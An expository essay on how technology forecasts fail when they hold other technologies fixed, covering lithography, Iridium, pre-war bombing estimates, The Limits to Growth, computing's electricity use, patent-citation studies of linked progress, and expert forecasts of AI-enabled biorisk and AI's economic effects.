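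An aperture of 1.0 was the next apparent barrier. No lens can exceed it in air, but engineers got past it by putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. ASML, the Dutch company that now makes most of the world's lithography machines, introduced its first such machine in 2003. In *ASML Introduces the Industry's Highest NA Immersion Tool for Volume Chip Production* (2005), the company announced an aperture of 1.2, beyond the "perceived" barrier, and it reached 1.35 two years later. A later machine with the same aperture has a resolution of 0.038 microns, according to ASML, 38 times finer than the 1977 limit. The aperture accounts for a factor of eight in that improvement, *k* for nearly four and the wavelength for only about 1.2.

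At that point *k* was about 0.27, close to the 0.25 that ASML gives as the physical limit. Chipmakers then printed finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times. In his 2016 talk *Forecasting Optical Lithography*, Flagello said that factories were printing features a twentieth of the wavelength of the light, and that "nobody predicted this."

### Complements that came late or never

The experts who expected X-rays to take over were also too optimistic about the masks and X-ray sources that complement an X-ray machine. An optical mask is typically five times larger than the pattern it prints, but an X-ray mask has to be the same size as the pattern, which makes it more fragile and harder to produce. Powerful X-ray sources were almost prohibitively expensive. Meanwhile, optical machines kept improving. Engineers had designed the first X-ray machines to print features of 1 to 1.5 microns,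 but by 1994 a replacement for optical machines had to print features of about 0.1 microns. IBM alone invested more than a billion dollars in X-ray lithography. VerWey (2024) reports in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* that IBM and the Japanese telephone company NTT later gave up because they could not solve the problems with the masks.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography did succeed, about 15 years late. A group of companies led by Intel formed in 1997 and aimed to have a machine ready for factories in 2004, but the first products with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019. The machine makes light with a wavelength of 0.0135 microns by firing lasers at 50,000 drops of tin a second. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off nearly flawless mirrors. For years the light sources were too weak, the masks had defects and the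 resists were not good enough. In 2005, a keynote speaker wrongly predicted that nobody would ever "print a wafer for profit with EUV".

This delay did not stop chips from improving. The industry's official roadmap had said that keeping up the pace would require a new kind of lithography by 2005, but engineers found ways to make better chips with the older optical machines. That was expensive. ASML estimates that a chip of the 7-nanometre generation takes 34 lithography steps on the older machines and nine with EUV. A forecaster in 1997 who correctly predicted that EUV would be late, but assumed that optical machines would not improve, would have expected progress to stall around 2005. Correcting one mistaken assumption about other technologies can make a forecast worse if another mistaken assumption had been cancelling it out.

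The same contest continues between two generations of EUV machine. The newer one has an aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33. In July, ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel was using it for some layers of a mass-produced processor. But it costs about $400 million, and LaPedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* reports that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has no plans to adopt it soon because of the price. TSMC is getting finer patterns out of its existing machines, and Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* points out that this reduces the advantage of buying new ones.

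Forecasts outside chipmaking have also failed because complementary technologies arrived late. In 2004, California's governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, announced a "hydrogen highway" that would have filling stations every 20 miles along the state's main roads by 2010. Carmakers started selling hydrogen cars, but two decades after the announcement California had only a few dozen stations.

### Iridium

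Engineers at Motorola conceived the Iridium satellite phone in 1987, when mobile phones worked only in a few large cities. They planned to relay calls between satellites in low orbit so that customers could phone from anywhere on Earth. According to *The Rise and Fall of Iridium* (MacCormack and Herman, 2000), the company expected 1.4 million subscribers in its first year and calculated that it would be profitable with 700,000. Service began in November 1998, with 66 satellites, a $3,000 handset and calls at $3 or more a minute. Iridium filed for bankruptcy nine months later. By the end of 1999 it had signed up 55,000 subscribers, about 4% of the original forecast.

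The forecast left out how far mobile networks on the ground would spread. The company's market research included interviews with 25,000 people in 42 countries, but those people were describing what they needed while coverage was poor. The number of mobile subscribers worldwide rose from 11 million in 1990 to 319 million in 1998. As coverage spread, fewer travellers needed a satellite phone.

Iridium could have anticipated most of this growth by extending a trend. In 1993, when it finished raising its first $800 million, the world had 34 million mobile subscribers, up about 46% a year since 1990. Five more years at that rate would give 223 million in 1998, which is 30% below the actual number but more than six times the 1993 figure. By 1995, some analysts expected more than 100 million subscribers in the United States alone by 2000. In 1997, the year Iridium launched its first satellites,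 its chief executive, Edward Staiano, admitted that the company had "underestimated the growth of cellular", and Iridium redesigned its phone to use ground networks as well. But its leaders did not revise their customer targets, according to NCSES's *Case study*, an American government summary of the failure.

Iridium had other problems besides competition from ground networks. Sheth and Sisodia (1999), in *Why Cell Phones Succeeded Where Iridium Failed*, point out that the handset weighed a pound and did not work inside buildings or cars. Handsets also arrived months late, the sales force was too small, and the system could serve only about 25,000 users at a time. Iridium would probably have missed its forecast even if ground networks had stopped growing in 1990, though by a smaller margin.

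Iridium's later history gives some idea of the demand that remained. Investors bought the satellites for $25 million in 2000 and concentrated on customers beyond the reach of ground networks, such as soldiers, ships and mining companies. *Inside One Company's Stalled Attempt to Blanket the World with Internet Connectivity* (Dillow, 2016) reports that the new company needed only 60,000 subscribers to survive and had 782,000 by 2015. The original company had nearly 60,000 when it failed, but it also had $3.4 billion of debt. It could not start small and expand, because a global service needs dozens of satellites before it can carry any calls.

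Forecasters had also made the opposite mistake about ground networks. A study for Bell Labs in the late 1970s predicted 800,000 subscribers by 2000, but the United States already had 86 million in 1999. Even in the early years of the service, handsets cost thousands of dollars and worked only in cars. The prediction might have been about right if phones had stayed that way.

### Deaths from bombing

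Before the Second World War, many people in Britain feared a "knock-out blow", a bombing campaign so destructive that the government would have to surrender within days or weeks (Airminded, *Facing Armageddon*, 2008). Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, had warned in 1932 that the bomber would always get through. Around 1938, officials assumed that Germany could drop 3,500 tons of bombs on London in the first day and 700 tons a day after that. They expected each ton to kill 24 people and seriously wound another 24. Airminded's *Repost* takes these figures from Richard Titmuss's official history, *Problems of Social Policy* (1950).

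Over the 60 days planners thought the war might last, that comes to 44,800 tons of bombs and almost 1.1 million deaths. An official committee had assumed in 1937 that as many as 600,000 people might die. Bombing killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the whole war. The fairest comparison is with roughly the first two months of the Blitz, when London was the main target of the German bombing campaign against British cities that began in September 1940. The wartime figures in the table are approximate.

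| | Forecast for 60 days | London, September to mid-November 1940 | Forecast too high by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tons of bombs | 44,800 | 13,700 | 3 |
| Deaths per ton | 24 | 0.9 | 27 |
| Deaths | 1.1 million | 12,000 | 90 |

Radar is the best-known technology that Baldwin's warning left out. British engineers first demonstrated it in 1935. By 1940, a chain of coastal radar stations was tracking incoming aircraft, and controllers on the ground used the information to direct fighters. The fighters shot down so many aircraft in daylight raids that Germany switched mainly to bombing at night, which helped to limit the tonnage of bombs it dropped.

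But radar cannot explain why each ton of bombs killed so few people. In the autumn of 1940, British fighters and guns hit few bombers at night, so most got through, as Baldwin had said they would. Radar and fighter control therefore explain at most the threefold error in tonnage, and probably less, because Germany had not built its air force for such a campaign. According to the South African Military History Society, the German general Hellmuth Felmy did not believe his bombers could deliver a knock-out blow.

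Most of the error came from the estimate of deaths per ton, which relied heavily on the deadliest raids of the First World War. A raid on London on 13 June 1917, for example, killed 162 people. German raids killed 1,413 people in Britain during the war, according to *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015). German aircraft dropped roughly 300 tons of bombs, so there were about five deaths per ton. The planners' figure was therefore about five times too high even for the previous war, because they mishandled the data by relying on the worst raids. The remaining factor of about five came from later changes, including shelters, evacuation and the blackout, which the planners left out by holding other technologies fixed.

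The planners were right that bombers would become far more destructive. If they had assumed that nothing had changed since 1918, they would have made the opposite mistake and predicted too few casualties. In the worst month of the First World War, air raids and shelling from ships killed or seriously wounded about 600 people in Britain. In September 1940, bombing killed or seriously wounded more than 16,000.

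Their forecast affected policy. According to Airminded's *The Shadow of the Bomber* (2005), Uri Bialer's 1980 book of the same name found that ministers largely shared the public's fear, and that this fear influenced both defence and foreign policy. When war broke out, hospitals sent patients home to free beds for casualties who did not come. Homelessness, however, took the authorities almost completely by surprise, according to a review of Titmuss's book in The Spectator (1950). Shelters and evacuation saved people but not their houses. Because the forecast left out shelters and evacuation, it overestimated the dead and wounded and drew attention away from the homeless.

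### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, used the computer model World3 to project the world's population, industry, food, resources and pollution to 2100. In its "standard run", growth continues until resources become so expensive to extract that industry collapses, followed by the population. The run assumes no major change in the relationships that had governed the world until then.

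The book also included runs with better technology, which doubled the supply of resources, cut both resource use and pollution per unit of output to a quarter, and doubled crop yields. Even with all of these improvements together, the simulated world collapsed before 2100. But each improvement happened only once. A simplified calculation shows why that matters. Suppose the world has enough of a resource to last 250 years at today's rate of use, and output grows by 4% a year.

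| Change in the amount needed per unit of output | Years until the resource runs out |
| --- | --- |
| None | 60 |
| Falls to a quarter at once, then stays there | 93 |
| Falls by 2% every year | 90 |
| Falls by 4% every year | 250 |
| Falls by 5% every year | Never |

Cutting use to a quarter adds only about 33 years, because growth of 4% a year soon cancels the saving. An annual improvement of 2% adds about as much time. If the improvement keeps pace with growth, the resource lasts as long as it would with no growth.

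A group at the University of Sussex made this their main objection in *Models of Doom* (1973), edited by Sam Cole, Christopher Freeman, Marie Jahoda and Keith Pavitt. They reran the model with technology that kept improving by a percent or two a year, and the collapse was postponed indefinitely. World3 can avoid collapse with slower progress than the simplified calculation requires, because each person's resource use levels off as incomes rise. Freeman called the original work "Malthus with a computer", after the economist who argued in 1798 that population would outgrow the food supply.

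The Limits team replied that the Sussex group had just assumed technology would solve the problem. Technologies cost money and take years to spread, and removing the last tenth of a pollutant usually costs far more than removing the first. Their 2004 update let technology keep improving, but with costs and a delay of about 20 years. In one run that combined many such improvements, the world avoided a sudden collapse, but the cost of the technologies eventually lowered living standards.

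Both sides held something fixed, as the standard run left out continuing progress and the Sussex runs assumed a constant rate of progress. A constant rate has often been the better guess over a few decades, as it was for lithography, but past trends don't prove that it will last a century.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) included a table showing that known gold reserves would last nine years if use kept growing and nobody found any more, or 29 years if there were five times as much gold. Critics often say that the book predicted the world would run out of gold by 1981, but they mistake a calculation that held other things equal for a forecast.

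Graham Turner found in 2008 that three decades of data were close to the model's standard run, and in 2014 he suggested that a decline in industrial output might be about to begin. The pandemic cut world output in 2020, but output soon recovered and kept growing. In 2021, Gaya Herrington found that the data fitted two other runs best, one with twice the original resources and one with rapid technical progress. The first ends in collapse and the second in a milder decline, but they had barely diverged by then, so nobody could tell from the data which was right. The standard run probably put the turning point too early, but nobody yet knows by how much.

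### Computers and the power grid

In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that computers and the internet could be using half of America's electricity within a decade. Their article, "Dig more coal – the PCs are coming", argued that the country would need many more power stations. In 2010, data centres, the buildings that house the computers running online services, used only about 2% of American electricity. Including home and office computers would raise that share, but not to anywhere near half.

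Part of the error came from overestimating how much electricity computing already used, which involved no assumption about future technology. Mills had estimated that the internet used 8% of the country's electricity. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked his assumptions and found this about eight times too high. Mills put the share for all computing at about 13%, which would have to rise fourfold to reach half. The laboratory later estimated that share at about 3%, which would have to rise 17-fold.

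The forecast also underestimated efficiency. Flat screens replaced bulky monitors, laptops replaced desktop machines, and chips did more work with each unit of electricity. Eric Masanet and colleagues measured the effect for data centres in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020). Between 2010 and 2018, computing in the world's data centres rose by 550%, but their electricity use rose by only about 6%, to 205 terawatt-hours. Electricity per unit of computing fell by about 20% a year. Operators had bought better servers, run several tasks on each machine and moved work from small computer rooms to large centres that use less electricity for cooling. A forecaster in 2010 who knew how much computing would grow but held efficiency fixed would have predicted about 1,260 terawatt-hours for 2018, about six times the actual figure.

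It was also a mistake to conclude that data centres would always use about 200 terawatt-hours a year, because computing went on to grow faster than efficiency improved. Masanet and colleagues had warned that efficiency could offset about one more doubling of computing, but might not keep up after that. Their colleagues at Berkeley estimated in 2024 that American data centres had gone from using 58 terawatt-hours in 2014 to 176 in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, with AI causing much of the recent growth. The International Energy Agency's world figure for 2024, 415 terawatt-hours, is about twice the 2018 estimate, although the two used different methods.

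### Why famous failures are a poor sample

The best-known story of this kind is false. In the story, *The Times* of London predicted in 1894 that horse manure would bury the city's streets nine feet deep within 50 years, because nobody foresaw the car. Nobody has found such an article, and the newspaper said in 2018 that it had never published one. An essay from 2004 popularized the quotation. Manure was a real nuisance in the 1890s, but Italy's *Corriere della Sera* wrote in 1896 that cars would clear it from the streets.

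True stories can also mislead, because people remember forecasts that failed badly more than they remember others. Suppose that 1,000 forecasts hold other technologies fixed and 50 of them fail badly. If writers retell half of those failures but only 1% of the rest, readers will hear about 25 failures and about 10 of the others. Failures would make up more than 70% of the cases readers hear about but only 5% of all forecasts. The five cases here have the same bias, so they can show how the error works but not how common it is.

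Successful forecasts of this kind are easy to forget because nothing surprising happened. The Boeing 747 entered service in 1970 with a cruising speed of about 900 kilometres an hour, and new airliners still cruise at about that speed. A planner in 1970 who held the speed of air travel fixed for 50 years would have been right. Airlines put only 14 Concordes into service, although many people at the time expected supersonic airliners to take over long routes.

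The bias also affects whether the errors seem too pessimistic or too optimistic. In three of the five cases, people predicted a disaster or a shortage that has not happened, and such stories are popular with writers who want to show that pessimists are usually wrong. A forecast that missed a danger because it left out another technology is harder to find, since its author may never have mentioned the danger. To estimate fairly how often the assumption fails, someone would need to choose a list of forecasts before knowing how they turned out.

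## What patent records show about linked progress

Patent records largely avoid this bias because they include dull inventions as well as famous ones. Researchers have used them to measure how much progress in one field depends on progress in others. They have also tested whether forecasts that include these links are more accurate than forecasts that treat each field separately. Treating each field separately is the form of the fixed-technology assumption that is hardest to spot.

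### Citations as traces of borrowed knowledge

A patent lists earlier inventions that it builds on, and the patent office assigns each patent to one or more fields. Counting the citations between fields gives an estimate of which fields draw on which. Suppose a year's drone patents contain 1,000 citations: 500 to other drone patents, 300 to battery patents and 200 to camera patents. Each weight is a share of those citations, so drones have a weight of 0.5 on their own field, 0.3 on batteries and 0.2 on cameras. Battery patents may rarely cite drone patents, so a link can be stronger in one direction than the other.

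Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, mapped these links in 1.8 million American patents and found that they change slowly. The strengths of the links in one decade correlated at more than 0.9 with those in the next decade, and at more than 0.8 with those two decades later. A forecaster can therefore measure the links in one period and use them in the next.

Surveys of research managers cited in *Dynamic patterns of knowledge flows across technological domains* (Kim and Magee, 2017) suggested that patent citations are a noisy but reasonably good guide to what inventors learned from. Some of the noise comes from applicants who leave out earlier inventions for strategic reasons. Citation habits also differ between fields and have changed over time.

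### Two fields that share knowledge

*Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics* (Pichler, Lafond and Farmer, 2020) is the most direct test of the fixed-technology assumption. The researchers used 9.83 million American patents granted between 1836 and 2017, sorted into about 650 fields and connected by 91 million citations. They first found that, between 2000 and 2010, patenting tended to grow quickly in a field when it also grew quickly in the fields it cited. The relationship disappeared when they redirected each field's citations to other fields at random.

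They explain this with a model in which a field produces new knowledge from its own research and from the knowledge that already exists, both in that field and in the fields it cites. Once growth has settled down, the model reduces to

growth of knowledge = *α* × growth of research + *β* × average growth of the cited fields.

The average uses the citation weights and includes the field itself. The number *α* measures how strongly new knowledge responds to research, and *β* measures how strongly it responds to existing knowledge.

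Pichler and colleagues illustrate the model with two fields, setting *α* and *β* to 0.5. Half of each field's citations go to itself and half to the other field. If research grows by 2% a year in the slow field and 5% in the fast one, the slow field's knowledge grows by 2.75% a year and the fast field's by 4.25%. Each of these rates is half the field's own research growth plus half the average knowledge growth of the two fields. That average is 3.5%, so the slow field's rate is 1 + 1.75 = 2.75% and the fast field's is 2.5 + 1.75 = 4.25%.

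Suppose a government doubles the growth rate of research in the slow field to 4%. The last row of the table shows what a forecaster would predict if they knew about the links but assumed that the fast field would keep growing at its old rate.

| Case | Growth of slow field's knowledge | Growth of fast field's knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No links, research grows by 2% and 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Links, research grows by 2% and 5% | 2.75% | 4.25% |
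| No links, slow field's research grows by 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Links, slow field's research grows by 4% | 4.25% | 4.75% |
| The same, but the forecaster holds the fast field at 4.25% | 4.08% | 4.25% |

The forecaster is nearly right about the slow field, predicting 4.08% instead of 4.25%, so someone who studied only that field would hardly notice an error. But the forecaster misses the fast field's rise completely. That field grows half a percentage point a year faster than predicted, which over 20 years would leave it with about 10% more knowledge than the forecaster expected.

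A forecaster who looked only at each field's own research would overestimate growth in the fast field and underestimate it in the slow one. The fast field grows by 4.25% instead of 5% because it depends partly on the slower field, and the slow field grows faster than it would alone because it depends partly on the fast one.

Setting *β* at 0.5 makes the links weaker than they appear to be in the patent data. Pichler and colleagues estimated *β* at 0.85 for growth over one year and 0.94 for growth over ten. (If *β* were above 1, growth would keep accelerating.) With *β* at 0.85 and the rest of the example unchanged, doubling the slow field's research growth would raise its knowledge growth by 3.8 percentage points and the fast field's by 2.8. A forecaster who held the fast field's growth fixed would predict a rise of only 1.7 points in the slow field, less than half the correct figure. The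 error is larger than with *β* at 0.5 because each field's progress speeds up the other more, which in turn adds more to its own growth.

According to the model, five of the real fields would benefit more from faster research in some other field than in their own. The five include hand tools and emergency protective circuits, and all rely heavily on patents in medical diagnosis and surgery.

### The forecasting test

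A model can fit past data well and still forecast badly, and adding detail often makes forecasts worse. To test for this, Pichler and colleagues fitted their model to data from 1947 to 2002 and used it to predict the number of patents in each field for every year from 2003 to 2017. They compared its predictions with those of standard statistical models that use only each field's own history.

They measured the gain as the difference between the two models' percentage errors. Suppose a field produced 1,000 patents in a year. If the single-field model predicted 1,600 and the linked model 1,320, the errors would be 60% and 32%, for a gain of 28 percentage points. In one version of the test, the researchers gave the linked model the actual growth of each field's neighbours after 2002. In the other, they gave it only information from 2002 and earlier.

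| Result | Neighbours' future growth known | Neighbours' future growth unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average gain | 28 points | 20 points |
| Fields with a better forecast on average | 86% | 63% |
| Fields with a significantly better forecast | 69% | 41% |
| Fields with a significantly worse forecast | 6% | 18% |

Only the right-hand column shows what a real forecaster could have done. Encouragingly, most of the average gain remains when the forecaster doesn't know how neighbouring fields will develop. But including the links made the forecast significantly worse for almost one field in five, so a forecaster who cares about one particular technology can't count on an improvement.

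The average may also overstate the linked model's advantage. A forecast can be too high by any percentage but too low by at most 100%, so a few fields where the single-field model overshot badly could account for much of the gain. Some of the gain might also come from combining information about many fields, which can make forecasts more stable even if the links are wrong. Running the same model with random links would separate this effect from that of the links themselves. And since all the forecasts started from 2002, they test the model on only one period.

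When the neighbours' growth was known, the gain rose from about 3 points after one year to a peak of about 63 points in 2009. This fits the idea that neighbours matter more over longer periods. It could also reflect events that affected most fields at once, such as the financial crisis, because the neighbours' growth would then reveal that patenting had slowed everywhere. Treating fields separately made the forecasts less accurate, but the measure doesn't show whether they were too high or too low.

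### Which field leads

Two fields can grow together because one builds on the other, or because the same boom drives growth in both. Acemoglu and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using timing. They measured the links between fields from citations made before 1995, then predicted each field's patenting from 1995 to 2004 using patents produced at least a year earlier in the fields it draws on.

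Chemical coatings and nuclear and X-ray technology, for example, had similar rates of patenting between 1975 and 1984. About a quarter of the citations that nuclear and X-ray patents made to other fields went to electrical measuring and testing. Coatings patents made a similar share of theirs to a group of miscellaneous chemicals. From 1985 to 1994, patenting grew much faster in the miscellaneous chemicals than in electrical measuring. In the following decade, patenting grew twice as much in coatings as in nuclear and X-ray technology.

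Across all fields, the predictions explained 55% of the differences in how many patents fields produced. Much of this is unsurprising, since large fields tend to stay large. When the researchers compared each field with its own usual level and removed overall ups and downs in patenting, the predictions explained 14%. The second figure is more useful to a forecaster who already knows which fields are large and wants to know which will speed up. Both percentages measure how well the predictions fit the years used to estimate the relationship, so they are weaker evidence about forecasting than the test by Pichler and colleagues.

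Growth in the fields that a technology draws on predicted its later patenting, but growth in the fields that draw on it did not. If a shared boom were the cause, both would probably have predicted it. Almost all the effect came from each technology's ten most important sources, out of more than 400 possible ones, so a forecaster may need to follow only a few neighbouring fields. But the results depended on keeping at least some computer and communication fields in the data. This makes them better evidence that computing spreads to other fields than that any two fields linked by citations will grow together.

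Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini (2023), in *A new mapping of technological interdependence*, found weaker links. They compared the wording of 6.5 million patent summaries from 1976 to 2021 and treated two of 128 fields as close if they shared many distinctive terms. A patent for predicting when factory machines will fail, for instance, shares more of these terms with one for scheduling their repairs than with one for glue. This method picks up connections that inventors don't cite, but it can't show which field learned from the other.

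With heavily cited patents given more weight, a 1% rise in patenting in fields with similarly worded patents was associated with a 0.54% rise in a field's own patenting. This fell to 0.12% after the researchers accounted for the field's existing stock of patents, its inventors and its number of applicants. In the adjusted estimate, doubling patenting in the similar fields would be associated with about 8% more patents in the field, compared with about 84% more for doubling the field's own stock.

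This doesn't necessarily contradict the larger estimates by Pichler and colleagues. A field's stock of patents includes inventions that its neighbours helped make possible years ago, so removing the effect of the stock also removes some of the neighbours' past influence. But another check by Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues gives a reason to think the larger estimates are too high. When they allowed for outside events that affect some fields more than others, the 0.54% fell to 0.22%, even without accounting for the field's own stock. The main equation in Pichler and colleagues' study has no separate term for such events.

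The links may also have become stronger. Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues examined patenting in each field after the year its neighbours made their largest leap. They found no consistent response over the whole period, but from 1995 onwards, patenting in the field rose within five years and then returned to normal. They found no such response when they identified neighbours by citations instead of wording. On this evidence, a forecaster who held neighbouring fields fixed would have made little error in the 1980s and a larger one since.

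Some fields belong to loops, in which each field draws on another in the loop. *Technology networks* (Napolitano et al., 2018) found that fields in such loops, or fed by them, at first produced about twice as many patents on average as other fields, and by 2011 produced ten times as many. Loops could explain this gap, because progress in one field can lead to further progress in the same field by way of the others, as in the two-field example. But large fields are also more likely to attract the citations that make them part of a loop.

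### AI's links to other fields

Inventors increasingly combine fields. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering multi-technology convergence patterns with hypergraphs*, found that the average American patent covered 1.47 fields in 1984 and 2.06 in 2018. Computing replaced chemistry at the centre of most new combinations. New combinations also became more frequent. Of the combinations that were absent or rare in 1999–2003, 494 became common in the next five years, compared with 1,978 of those that were absent or rare in 2009–2013.

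This seems to conflict with the finding by Acemoglu and colleagues that links change slowly, but they used broader fields and their data ended in 2004. Kim and Magee studied 29 technologies up to 2013 and found that knowledge flows grew mostly among technologies that already had links. A forecaster can probably rely on the broad pattern for a decade, but with less confidence about which specific technologies inventors will combine with computing.

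Patenting in AI and robots is more closely linked in some countries than in others. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso, 2026) separates patents from 1980 to 2019 into AI itself, traditional robots, and robots with AI built in. Patenting of robots with AI began to grow rapidly in the early 2010s. It had a stable long-run relationship with patenting in AI itself in China, but only a weak one in the United States. Europe, Japan and South Korea were in between. Chinese universities and public bodies contribute many of the patents, so government plans that support both technologies could produce the Chinese pattern even if neither technology helped the other much. A forecast that treats AI and robots separately would probably make a larger error for China than for the United States.

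Morse and Nain (2026), in *AI-Absorbing Innovation*, used citations to identify patents outside information technology that build on AI. They found that the United States has a dominant and growing share of these patents.

The fields that AI connects to can also change. *The anatomy of Green AI technologies* (Emer, Mina and Vandin, 2025) examines about 63,000 patents that combine AI with technologies for limiting climate change or adapting to it. Inventors had moved away from combustion engines towards data processing, small local power grids and water management on farms. A forecaster who relied on the older links would have looked for AI's effect on emissions in combustion engines and missed its effect on power grids.

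### From inventions to performance and use

More patents don't necessarily mean better technology. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) report that researchers have reliable measurements of how fast performance improves for just over 30 technologies, which account for less than 15% of American patents. For most fields, nobody can check whether a burst of patenting made products better or cheaper. Patents also don't show how many people use an invention.

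Patent citations also capture only one kind of coupling, the use of one field's knowledge as an input to another. AI depends on electricity, for example, whether or not AI patents cite patents on power generation. In the model by Pichler and colleagues, progress in one field can only help the others, so the model leaves out substitutes and countermeasures. Fibre optics may have drawn on some of the same knowledge as communication satellites, even as it replaced them commercially.

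The model also keeps the list of fields fixed, so a new technology can enter only as growth in an existing field. Pichler and colleagues sorted the patents with the latest classification system, so their forecasts from 2002 relied on categories that nobody had at the time. Even now, the boundaries of AI are uncertain. Depending on the definition, AI accounted for between 3% and 17% of American patents in 2019.

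All the estimates of how strongly fields affect each other come from data that end in 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT was released. If AI now speeds up research in many fields at once, those estimates are probably too low. Citations could miss much of the change, because a chemist who uses AI to design a molecule has no need to cite an AI patent. Patent records also take years to fill in. Huang and colleagues had data up to 2023 but based their main analysis on patents filed by 2018, because many later applications were still pending. With a similar delay, researchers will not have a full record of the inventions of 2026 until about 2031.

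## What experts forecast when other technologies may change

Patent records show only existing links between technologies. To study links that may form later, researchers can ask experts for conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume some other event happens. A researcher asks an expert for the chance of a harm, then asks again assuming a particular safeguard is in place. If the answer changes, the expert believes the harm and the safeguard are linked, and a larger change means the expert believes the link is stronger.

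In an invented example, a forecaster puts the chance of a major cyberattack on a country's power grid next year at 4%. The forecaster would say 1% if the grid's operators had installed software that repairs flaws automatically, and 5% if they had not. These answers fit together only if the forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance of installation, because

0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 5% = 4%.

Someone who held the grid's software fixed would forecast 5%. The forecaster's 4% already allows for the new software, but nobody could tell that from the number alone.

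Unlike a randomised experiment, a conditional forecast does not isolate cause and effect. For example, a government might require repair software because attacks have become more common. A forecaster who learns of this law could reasonably raise their estimate of the chance of an attack, even if the software works well.

### AI and human-caused epidemics

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) applied this method to biology in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest knew only one.

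Each forecaster estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then estimated it again under thirteen suppositions about what AI could do by early 2026. One was that AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix failed experiments. In other questions, AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus, with or without new safeguards.

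| Supposition | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% |

One safeguard was for AI companies to keep their best models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. The other was for major economies to require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders. Together they would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. If both came into force, a forecast that left them out would be three times too high. The 0.4% covers both measures, so it doesn't show how much DNA screening alone would reduce the risk.

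The 1.25% forecast does not hold other technologies fixed either, because experts could allow for the chance that governments and companies would introduce the safeguards anyway. If they put that chance at 30%, for example, their forecast for a world without the safeguards would be about 1.6%.

The figures are rough. Enabling half of non-experts to make a live virus is surely more dangerous than answering questions about failed experiments, yet the median forecast for it was slightly lower. The experts may also have taken a high test score in early 2026 as a sign that AI would become much more capable by 2028. If so, the rise to 1.5% reflects later AI progress as well as the skill the test measures.

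Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The experts had forecast that the risk for 2028 would be about 1.5% if this happened. Yet when the institute surveyed a different mix of forecasters later that year, their median forecast was still 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. Perhaps the first panel had overestimated how much such a test score would raise the risk, or the second had not taken the score into account.

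### A laboratory trial

The later survey accompanied a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI in biology. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use LLMs from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes.

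Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report what 77 forecasters expected. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group would complete all three tasks. The actual rates were 6.6% (about five people) and 5.2% (about four). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest uplift, but a rate of 27% would have meant about 21 people in the LLM group. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40% for the LLM group, and generalist forecasters were closest, at 16%. These groups of forecasters were small, so the ranking is uncertain.

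Three months later, 65 of the forecasters reconsidered the risk of an epidemic. After learning the results, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters also considered a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. If 25% of the LLM group and only 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median forecast for an epidemic was 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it was 1.3%. A fivefold increase in novices' success would raise the risk only about twofold, which makes sense if novices account for a small part of the risk or if other barriers remain.

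The two surveys show how much a forecast depends on the choice of condition. AI reached the virologists' test score years earlier than most experts expected, but gave novices far less help in the laboratory than forecasters predicted. People would have raised their forecasts if they had heard only about the test and lowered them if they had heard only about the trial. The laboratory result is closer to the actual harm, but it covers only novices and models from mid-2025. Forecasters expected the LLM group's success rate to be 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Those figures could also be too low, given how badly experts underestimated progress on the test.

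### Economic growth with robots and automated science

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about several technologies at once in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed economists, staff of AI companies, AI policy researchers, "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in past forecasting tournaments) and members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed it, so those who did may be unusual. The researchers weighted the economists' answers to make them more representative.

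Participants estimated the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI researchers finish years-long projects in months or even days, and invent new materials for storing energy and cancer cures tailored to the patient. A robot can wash the dishes and fix the plumbing at the same time in any home in the world, faster and more reliably than most people. Factory robots can do even the most dexterous work. The AI must cost no more than a human professional. The scenario describes what the technology can do, and participants had to judge how quickly people would adopt it.

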